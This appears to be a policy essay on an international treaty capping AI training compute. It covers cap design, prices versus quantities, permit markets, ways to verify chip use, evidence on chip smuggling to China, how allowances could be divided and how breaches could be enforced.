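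The obvious answer is a cap that tightens:

next year's cap = this year's cap × permitted growth in effective compute ÷ expected efficiency gain

Suppose governments want effective compute to double each year and expect efficiency to rise tenfold each year. They would need to cut the cap by 80% a year. If efficiency only doubled each year, effective compute would fall by 60% a year. If it rose fiftyfold, effective compute would grow tenfold. A schedule fixed years in advance is therefore close to a guess, and governments would need to measure progress and adjust the cap at least once a year.

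Christoph points to the EU's carbon market, which tightened its cap after issuing too many allowances. But the EU took three years to replace its first set of allowances, and in that time a constant compute cap could become a thousand times looser. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that regulators might struggle to keep rules based on a model's training compute up to date, and a compute cap could have the same problem. A small council like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could act faster than the EU or Kyoto's nearly 200 members, if the United States and China agreed on the new cap.

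Lower limits are also harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later, or 100 if they become ten times as efficient each year. Barnett expects limits on compute to become unworkable eventually if this continues, for example once a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. A cap can therefore delay dangerous models for some years, but to delay them much longer, governments would probably also have to restrict research on algorithms, which no permit market does.

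### A price or a quantity?

Governments could tax compute instead of capping it and let companies decide how much to use. If governments knew what every cut would cost and achieve, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out which is better when governments are unsure about costs. A tax fixes what companies pay for the last unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap fixes the quantity but leaves that price uncertain.

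The rule depends on two slopes. As companies give up more compute, the cost of each further cut rises by C″, and its benefit changes by B″, which is negative because the most dangerous compute should go first. The advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cost of a further cut, a measure of how wrong the government's estimate may be. If Δ is positive, a price is better. Since σ² and C″² are always positive, Δ is negative, and a quantity is better, when the benefit of further cuts falls more steeply than their cost rises.

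Suppose the government expects the best cut to be 10 units, at a price of 20. The cost of cutting one more unit rises by 2 with each unit cut, so C″ = 2. That cost then turns out to be either 4 higher or 4 lower than expected, with equal chances, so σ² = 16. If it is higher, a tax of 20 leads companies to cut only 8 units, while a cap still makes them cut 10.

| | Best cut if costs are high | Cut under the tax | Cut under the cap | Δ |
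|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit falls slowly (B″ = −0.5) | 8.4 | 8 | 10 | +3 |
| Benefit falls steeply (B″ = −6) | 9.5 | 8 | 10 | −8 |

Many economists prefer a tax for carbon because warming depends on emissions over many decades, so emitting a little more or less in one year hardly changes the harm from the next tonne.

A sudden threshold of harm is an extreme version of the second row. If a run is safe up to seven units and dangerous at eight, preventing the eighth unit is worth a great deal and preventing the seventh is worth almost nothing. B″ is then very large and negative, and even a small mistake in the tax could be disastrous. One of Weitzman's examples is a level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. In such situations, he concludes, "it doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices".

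But nobody knows where the threshold for AI is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between one and ten units, each extra unit in that range adds the same chance of disaster. Expected harm then rises in a straight line, so B″ is zero and the rule favours a tax. In practice, choosing a tax might make little difference, because a tax that reflected even a small chance of losing control of AI could be so high that nobody would pay it, and so it would work like a ban.

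A better argument for a quantity limit is that the cost and benefit of cuts probably rise together. If AI turns out more powerful than expected, giving up compute costs companies more but also prevents more harm. Under a tax, companies would then buy more compute when it was most dangerous. Weitzman shows that such a positive correlation favours quantities. In the first row of the table, if the benefit of a cut always shifted by the same amount as its cost, Δ would change from +3 to −5.

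A tax also has an advantage when it applies to many companies with unrelated costs, because those that can cut at lower cost do more of the cutting. The leading AI companies are few and use similar chips and methods, so this advantage is probably small. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that the original rule still holds when several governments each choose a policy with the others in mind, but only if their uncertainties are independent. Uncertainties about AI probably aren't independent, since a breakthrough in one country soon affects the others.

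Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar answer without assuming a threshold. In Kang's model, the regulator knows the average harm per unit but not who causes it, and wants the policy with the best result in the worst case. For a harmful good, that policy is a ceiling on each user. Under a tax, the keenest buyers can pay and carry on, and they may cause most of the harm. A uniform tax is better if the regulator knows that the keenest buyers do less harm per unit than others, but the opposite seems more likely for AI. Kang's result therefore supports a fixed ceiling for each developer more than a tradable cap, which also lets the keenest buyers pay to use more.

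Better algorithms weaken a tax on compute just as they weaken a cap. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI companies on tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, gives the example of a model that becomes twice as efficient. The company then pays half as much compute tax on 1,000 tokens, although those tokens replace as much human work as before. A token tax avoids this problem, but it targets AI's effect on the economy and would not limit training.

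### Few buyers and saved permits

The EU's carbon market covers thousands of power stations and factories. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A market for those runs might have a handful of trades, and each large buyer could move the price.

Economists have compared competitive permit markets with ones dominated by a large company since at least Hahn (1981). In a competitive market, the initial allocation affects only who pays, but a dominant company can also influence the price. If it starts with more permits than it needs, it can hold some back to raise the price, and if it starts with too few, it can buy less to keep the price down. Either way, some permits don't reach the companies that could use them best.

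A company may also buy permits to keep a rival out. Suppose two developers would each earn $30 billion if both trained a new model, but either would earn $80 billion if only it could train one. The second developer would pay up to $30 billion for the permits it needs. The first would pay up to $50 billion to block it, the extra it would earn alone, so it would win the auction even if it left the permits unused. Steelmakers have much less chance of doing this with carbon allowances, because thousands of other companies sell them.

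Governments could limit the share of permits that any company may hold, and could auction permits regularly so that newcomers need not buy from a competitor. But a strict limit on holdings might prevent the largest training runs, which would be a loss if those runs are worth making. The limit would then act as a cap on each company's compute, with little trading between companies.

Saving permits for later is a bigger problem for compute than for carbon. Saved carbon allowances do little harm to the climate, because a tonne emitted later is still one tonne, but a saved compute permit allows more work as efficiency improves. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, a company that saved a one-unit permit for two years could do what takes 100 units today. Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save allowances, which makes sense for their aim of reducing electricity use but would be risky in a treaty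 meant to limit capability.

Permits could expire each year, or lose nine-tenths of their value for each year a company saves them. But if they expired, spare permits would become worthless at the end of each year, as the EU's did in 2007, and companies might start runs they didn't need just to use up their permits.

Compute is becoming easier to price. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated exchanges have announced futures contracts for compute, which let buyers and sellers fix a price in advance. The contracts could help companies plan, but they would not create more buyers for permits for the largest runs.

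### One unit for very different uses

Under a compute allowance, an operation that helps forecast the weather counts the same as one that helps train a model to break into computer networks. The Kyoto Protocol converted six gases into one unit, using scientists' measurements of how much each one warms the planet. No measurement gives a similar conversion rate between a chatbot and a model that designs viruses.

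The practical case for counting compute anyway is that regulators can estimate it before a training run begins, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. Compute works better for selecting models for closer inspection. A cap would rely on it much more heavily, because exceeding the limit would itself be a violation, whatever the model could do.

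Training compute is also an incomplete measure of risk. The Carnegie Endowment notes that capabilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and on the compute used to run it. Two companies could use the same number of permits to train similar models, and one could then build a far more dangerous system by connecting its model to other tools and letting it work longer on each problem.

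Christoph's answer is to weight permits by risk, so that a dangerous run needs more of them. The closest evidence comes from air pollution, where regulators can require a power station in a crowded area to use more permits per tonne. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2019) shows that such weights always help if the regulator has perfect information, but may not when damage and costs are both uncertain. In a large American programme, cutting pollution cost more than expected, and unweighted trading could produce a better result than weighted trading.

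Scientists can model where smoke goes and how many people breathe it, but an evaluator has much less evidence for deciding that one developer's run is twice as risky as another's. Coarse weights might still be useful. For example, runs for weather forecasting could need few permits and runs for general-purpose models many, without ranking the leading developers. A wrong weight would do less damage with a fixed ceiling on the size of runs, because a favourable rating would not let a developer exceed it.

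Defenders can also argue that a permit market would block fewer valuable projects than a ban. A ban on large runs stops a valuable medical project along with a reckless one, while under a tradable cap the medical project could go ahead if its developer bought enough permits. Christoph argues that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all", and this is probably right if the alternative is no limit, since even a badly designed cap limits how large a run can be. But developers would bid according to what a run could earn, and a reckless developer who expects to build the world's most powerful AI system could outbid almost any hospital.

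## Could other countries check that a compute limit is being kept?

Kyoto's reviewers checked each government's emissions inventory but did not measure emissions themselves. That was good enough for a treaty under which the most a country could gain from a false report was money. A country that broke a compute limit might end up with a more capable AI system than any of its rivals, so the other members would want stronger evidence. They would need to know how many AI chips exist, where the chips are and what they are being used for. Counting and locating chips mostly requires records and inspections. Finding out what they are being used for is much harder, and nobody has yet built most of the equipment for it.

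### What each kind of limit requires

| Limit | What members must know about the chips | What they must know about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips (Plan A) | How many each country has | Nothing |
| Inference allowances (Bornstein and Bedi) | How many each large company uses | Operations performed and electricity used |
| Limit on the share used for research (Dean and Larsen) | How many each company uses | The broad purpose of each job |
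| Ceiling on each training run (Scher and colleagues) | Where every sizeable group of chips is | The size of each run, and which jobs belong to it |
| Permits weighted by risk (Christoph) | The same | The same, plus how good the developer's safeguards are |

A brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board (United Nations, 2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that governments could verify now or soon. Verifying these would be enough to check a cap on chips but not a ceiling on training runs.

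*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the declared work happen as described? Did it follow the rules? Did the declared data centres do any other large jobs? And are there data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared? If a company reports a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations, for example, inspectors can confirm the figure and still miss a larger run in another building.

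The main methods differ in what they show and in how much they expose:

| Method | What it shows | Does it exist today? | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | How many chips exist and who first bought them | Yes, mostly in companies' private files | Customers and order sizes |
| Declared data centres | Where the chips should be | Governments could start now | The location of valuable sites |
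| Satellite and power data | Large sites and their rough capacity | Yes | Little that others cannot already see |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Yes, in other industries | A site's layout, equipment and security |
| Security features in chips | Which code a chip ran | Partly | Potentially everything the chip does |
| Attached monitoring devices | Whether activity matches the declared work | Not in a form that rivals would trust | Data passing between chips |
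| Re-running samples of work | Whether a declared job produced the recorded result | The method does, but not the trusted facilities | Models, code and users' conversations |

### Counting the chips

Few factories make AI chips, so inspectors could compare each factory's output with its deliveries and look for chips that never reached a registered buyer. According to Astral Codex Ten, American rules from January 2026, part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, already require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well the chips are protected from theft.

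Members would also need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips with the H100 by how many 8-bit operations, a fast and imprecise kind, they can perform each second. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion, so a chip rated at 5,937 trillion counts as three H100s. This measure is easy to check, but it ignores a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which also matter in a large training run.

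Estimates made without access to company records are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that it is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. Part of the uncertainty comes from smuggled chips, which may supply a third of China's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Counts of openly sold chips can also be wrong. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, and it cut its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

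Even with better records, a treaty would have to say whose limit chips count towards when a company in one country uses chips in another. ChinaTalk's figure, for example, includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. A register of owners would also not show who is training what, because cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

### Finding the data centres

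Each government would declare its data centres and the chips in them, and the others would compare the list with sales records, satellite images and electricity data. An H100 chip needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run at most about 80,000 of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so electricity data provide only a rough check on computing unless inspectors know which chips a site has.

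*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study from July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that governments can learn this way roughly what a rival is doing without its cooperation, but not the details of its computing.

A chip can also help to prove where it is by exchanging signed messages with a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives within four milliseconds of the computer sending a message, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the computer, because the signal has to travel both ways. This method needs no visit and reveals only a rough location, but it depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret.

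### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can check a site's declared chip count by looking at a random sample. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who checks 300 random positions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, because the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors see only what is there on the day they visit, so members would probably want cameras as well. Members might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into a site that does military work.

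Baker and colleagues also suggest relying on the people who work in AI. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, let inspectors interview staff, and use their intelligence agencies. None of this needs new technology. Better lie detectors might help with interviews, but they would also be easy to abuse. How well this approach works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It would probably work less well where reporting the government to foreigners is a serious crime.

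### Checking what the chips are doing

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes attestation, which some chips can already use to prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Confidential computing builds on this to prove which code is running in a protected part of the chip.

Such features could reveal more than any other method, but a country that relies on them has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. China would have little reason to trust an American chip's proof that an American company was keeping the rules, and the United States would have the same doubt about Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues add that members might have to replace older chips that aren't secure enough.

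The alternative is to attach devices that both sides have examined. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, while sensors measure things such as power use. Members could add these devices to existing data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* combines taps with re-running samples of the work:

1. The tap records the data that goes into and comes out of a group of chips.
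2. A simple, secure device calculates a digital fingerprint of each record. If anyone changes the record later, the fingerprint no longer matches.
3. Inspectors pick records at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection run the declared code again on the recorded inputs and compare the results.

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,000 random records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The same number is enough whether a data centre has a million records or a billion, so checking adds little to the cost of a large site. But a computer can give slightly different results when it repeats the same AI calculation, so companies would need software that prevents this.

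Re-running work could expose valuable models and private conversations to the inspectors' computers, so those computers would have to be isolated. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could avoid this problem by proving that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. The System Overview paper treats them as a backup until they are more mature.

Re-running samples confirms the declared jobs but does not rule out others. To do that, inspectors have to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing the chips did. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Power readings suggest that the chips were busy throughout, but the confirmed jobs account for only 6.9 million chip-hours. The missing 300,000 could be a measurement error, or they could hide a run of about 4 × 10²³ operations, assuming the chips worked at 40% of their top speed. Such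 a run would be below the ceiling of 10²⁴ proposed by Scher and colleagues, but 40 times the size at which their treaty starts to require approval. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 4% gap would be enough for a run four times the ceiling.

Kyoto's reviewers replaced poor data with estimates unfavorable to the country concerned. A compute treaty could similarly treat unexplained chip-hours as a single large run. This would give companies a good reason to keep complete records, but it would also punish some honest mistakes.

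### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues tried to reach conclusions that would survive bad luck, so they made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

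They then judged which agreements governments could verify:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

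A limit on training runs is a rule about what data centres compute, so by this assessment governments could not have verified one in 2025 but might be able to by about 2030. One scheme in the study would need monitoring hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they could run tests without exposing secrets. Weapons are harder to verify, partly because they move around and because no army wants to reveal how its weapons work.

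The study's assumptions are pessimistic about technology and secrecy, but its five-year forecast depends on governments making a serious effort. If efficiency keeps improving at the rates in the previous section, a much smaller group of chips could train a dangerous model within those five years, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites.

Baker and colleagues, also writing in July 2025, drew on 18 expert interviews and looked only at work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They found six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on such work: security features in chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If fully developed, each could provide meaningful evidence of it without the others. But a determined country could probably get around the three technical methods until researchers make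 much more progress, for example on tamper-proof enclosures and on software that can identify what a group of chips has been running.

How much it helps to combine methods depends heavily on whether they fail independently. Suppose each method has a 40% chance of catching a given violation. Six independent methods would together catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶), and the three that rely on people would catch it 78% of the time. But a government that could keep its engineers from talking to inspectors might also keep them from blowing the whistle or talking to spies. If those three methods always fail together, their combined chance of catching the violation is only 40%.

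These two reports support each other less than they seem to, because Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI verification, worked on both. Neither shows that China would accept such methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is better evidence of Chinese interest. Researchers from China and Western countries wrote it, and the Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November. It discusses three complementary approaches to verification (oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based) and how to turn broad goals into checkable claims.

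Shih and colleagues are more cautious than the 2025 reports. They say some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and talks with officials and companies. Researchers from both countries can agree on such an agenda long before their governments agree to inspections. American companies also want the tools. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI.

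### Disclosures that companies could start now

Verification could begin with companies' own records. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the report and that the company isn't using any hidden compute.

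Lifland thinks nearly every plan to slow AI, except switching off the chips, needs these disclosures. A rule requiring companies to get approval before a training run, for instance, is useless if they can train on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland also warns against delaying only the training runs, because researchers would keep improving algorithms and progress could jump once the runs resumed.

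The limit on research compute that Dean and Larsen propose depends on such disclosures, which would have four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records the chip-hours of every job, along with details such as the type of chip, who started the job, and the code or model it used.
2. **Classification.** AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. The company converts different chips into one unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
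3. **Publication.** It publishes the totals, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not make AI more capable.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor checks the report.

In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, 66% of compute counts as capabilities research. That includes 2% spent serving customers whose conversations the company later uses for training.

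Dean and Larsen say this basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown if companies were under pressure to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for research might be using 26%, almost a third more than the limit allows. Even 26% would be a large cut from 66%. But a 6% error would be far too large for checking a ceiling on each training run, because 6% of a million H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about half a day.

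*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would probably not be enough to detect secret AI development. Dean and Larsen's logs contain much more detail than their published totals, so this objection applies less to the audit than to what the public or a foreign government would see.

Deciding what counts towards a limit can cause problems too. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting compute, partly to prevent companies from gaming the rules and to avoid discouraging them from reducing risks. A company may run fewer safety tests if they count towards a limit on research, but if they are exempt, it has a reason to call other work a safety test.

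Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal penalties. They would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's AI law, SB 53, and later move them into financial disclosures. A company's board would then have a strong reason to check the figures itself. Project developers under the Clean Development Mechanism chose and paid their own auditors, and that experience suggests that a government or an independent body should choose the auditors here. In a treaty, the other country would want a say in the choice.

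### How much could stay hidden?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, thinks almost all the compute that matters is easy to find. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of it would be in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that would be hard to hide, and the sellers' customer records would help find others. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. The first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $40 million to $400 million for one that costs $40 billion.

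Whether the remaining 1.5% matters depends on the limit. Epoch AI's correction implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, so 1.5% would be about 300,000. A country with all of those in one place could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half hours. A limit of 10²⁴ operations therefore needs a far more complete search than Plan A predicts.

The gap is acceptable under Plan A because the plan is meant to prevent a country from secretly overtaking the rest, not to stop every large run. The project calculates that a hidden effort of this size would need more than ten years to reach the point where AI rapidly improves itself. Kokotajlo adds that if so little compute could produce superintelligence within two years, the big companies could do it in a few months, and the world would be in even more danger without a deal.

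That is a good reason not to give up on a treaty just because it might miss some chips. It gives less reason to expect the treaty to last, since a country that feared a secret breakthrough would still want to leave. Plan A would also make AI research public, which would make dangerous work easier to notice but give any hidden project the same new methods as everyone else.

Other critics object that tracking chips would require a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that inspections would apply to chip factories, large buyers and data centres, not to people's phones or laptops. Training one leading model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5 to 10% of the world's consumer devices, and no government could organise that in secret. Chipmakers would face unusually strict rules, but similar rules already apply to factories that make addictive medicines.

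In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that large data centres and chip factories are easier to observe than ordinary software development, but argues that being able to see compute does not make a deal politically possible. Friedman considers smaller steps more realistic, such as notifying each other of large projects, giving limited access to declared civilian sites and testing for the same dangerous capabilities. These steps would give inspectors practice and produce the first compute figures that both countries had checked, but they would not enforce a cap.

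## Who would have to join a compute agreement, and how could it be enforced?

Kyoto needed dozens of members because every economy burns fuel. AI compute is far more concentrated. The United States and China have more than four-fifths of it, and a few other countries supply nearly everything needed to make new chips. An agreement among so few countries should be easier to negotiate, but the United States and China are military rivals, and neither can easily force the other to comply.

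### Where the compute is

The United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of what became available in the first half of 2026. China has about 10%. These Epoch AI figures, reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, rest mainly on customs records. Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so the records show where most of the chips go first, but not whether a buyer later resold them. China has 18% of the world's chips by number, but a smaller share of computing power because it relies more on slower chips, partly as a result of American export controls.

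Only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres are in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). These sites, some still under construction, have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million in July 2026. An agreement that covered only the largest data centres would miss most of the world's AI compute, which is in smaller ones.

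Negotiators would have to word the conditions for entry into force carefully. Kyoto could take effect only once its members included countries with 55% of industrialised countries' emissions, and the United States alone would meet a similar condition for compute. Even a 90% condition could be met without China if everyone else joined. It would be simpler to state in the treaty that both the United States and China must join before it takes effect.

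### Who makes the chips

Some countries matter because of what they supply. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes most of the leading ones in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. The fast memory that AI chips need comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one, and Japanese companies make other essential equipment and materials. If these countries all joined, they could limit how many new chips are made.

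Taiwan's membership would be awkward because China claims the island as its territory and opposes its joining treaties as a state. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and a compute treaty might need a similar arrangement.

China is also building its own supply of AI chips. Huawei designs the Ascend series and runs a large data centre on them in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts the centre's capacity at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

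Epoch AI's figures also imply that Chinese factories had supplied at most about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, less than 5% of the world total at the time. China had obtained about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic factories combined, and about 220,000 of those came from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules.

It is harder to tell how fast that production is growing, because chips that China makes and packages at home never pass through Taiwan. China's share of the world's compute rises only if its compute grows faster than the world's, which has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If China's grew fivefold a year, its share would rise from 10% to 35% in three years, and the suppliers' power over China would weaken at about the same pace.

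### What export controls show about leakage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how people might get around a limit on compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

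The estimate averages two counts of the same trade. The first starts with the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations to have left the legal supply chain, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. The researchers reduce this figure to account for allegations that may be false, then increase it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each probably sells.

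The weakest assumption is the detection rate. Epoch AI's best guess, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If all the alleged cases were real, the total would be about 375,000 chips at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%.

Two other investigations used official records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared what China and Malaysia each reported about the same trade. The research group C4ADS (2026) looked for documents that name restricted Nvidia chips.

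| | What it found | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | Indictments, press reports and an assumed detection rate |
| Juniewicz | About $3 billion of chips through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 | China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, which recorded only $0.6 billion of exports |
| C4ADS | 50 shipments through Asia, worth $13.4 million | Trade records from 2023 to 2025 |
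| C4ADS | 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes | Government records for July 2025 to January 2026 |

The gap in the Malaysian figures could have innocent causes, since countries often record goods in transit differently. C4ADS's counts are certainly too low, because smugglers rarely name banned chips in the paperwork.

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of chip-smuggling allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither case is proven. If they are typical of smuggling, inspectors could catch much of it by watching a few very large buyers, although small dealers are less likely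 to be caught and so to appear on the list.

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators from both parties asked about Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

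In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denied believing that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling and has appointed a chief compliance officer. But Huang wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has an interest in sharing the blame, but it is probably right, since it cannot search warehouses or arrest dealers.

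Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without smuggling any. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include these rentals. A treaty that counted only the chips inside each country would also leave out the chips its companies rent abroad, much as Kyoto's count of a country's emissions left out those from making its imports.

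Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s amounted to about 3% of the world's compute but perhaps a third of China's. Under a world cap, smuggling on that scale could let a country with a 10% share use 13%.

A treaty might allow less smuggling than export controls do. China never agreed to the American controls, and reselling the chips is legal there. If China joined a treaty, it would have to ban the trade and could punish the dealers. The smuggling figures are therefore a better guide to non-members' behavior than to members', unless a member's government secretly helped the smugglers.

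### How to divide the allowances

The simplest rule would give each country allowances for the compute it already has. A division by population would favour poorer countries, and parity would give the United States and China the same amount. If the cap were 44 million H100-equivalents, the three rules would give roughly these results:

| Millions of H100-equivalents | United States | China | Everyone else |
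|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| Population | 2 | 7 | 35 |
| Parity, with other countries' share unchanged | 18 | 18 | 8 |

Allocating allowances by population looks hopeless as a starting point, because the United States would have to switch off 30 million H100-equivalents or buy allowances for them. Even at $1,000 a year each, the allowances would cost $30 billion a year.

Parity would require the United States to give up 14 million. China would be allowed more than four times its present compute, but unless the United States lifted its export controls, most of China's new allowances would at first be hot air, because it couldn't get the chips to use them. If countries could trade allowances, China could sell these back to the United States, and both would go on computing as before.

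Basing allowances on present holdings would suit the United States best, but Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. China might accept second place for a time, so negotiators could start from present holdings and move towards parity over ten years, raising China's share by about three percentage points a year. The United States would then have to agree by treaty to give up its lead, and its military would probably object.

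### Why equal rivals are harder to police

Another drawback of parity is that neither country has a lead that would give it time to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. The country behind makes progress through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If it secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it has less to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months rather than six to close the gap. The leader has that long to find out and respond.

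But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. In Gan's example, their compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats two years into the pause needs only 5.7 months to catch up. With less time to respond, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement is worth keeping only while that spending does not exceed what either country gains from the pause.

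| | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also commit to matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

If the trailing country had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The equal split that China is most likely to accept would therefore need the closest inspection.

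Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. Gan also assumes that each side will keep caring about the same costs and benefits, but a new government might see them differently. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for Plan A. Plan A's pause would last five years, and its cap would let members' stock of chips grow up to fourfold a year, the same rate as in Gan's example. In Gan's model, a cap that kept the number of chips constant would remove the problem, because the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking.

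### What members could do about a breach

Kyoto penalized countries that missed their targets by deducting from their future allowances, and Canada escaped this penalty by leaving. A compute agreement would need a response to violations that takes effect within months and still works against a country that has left.

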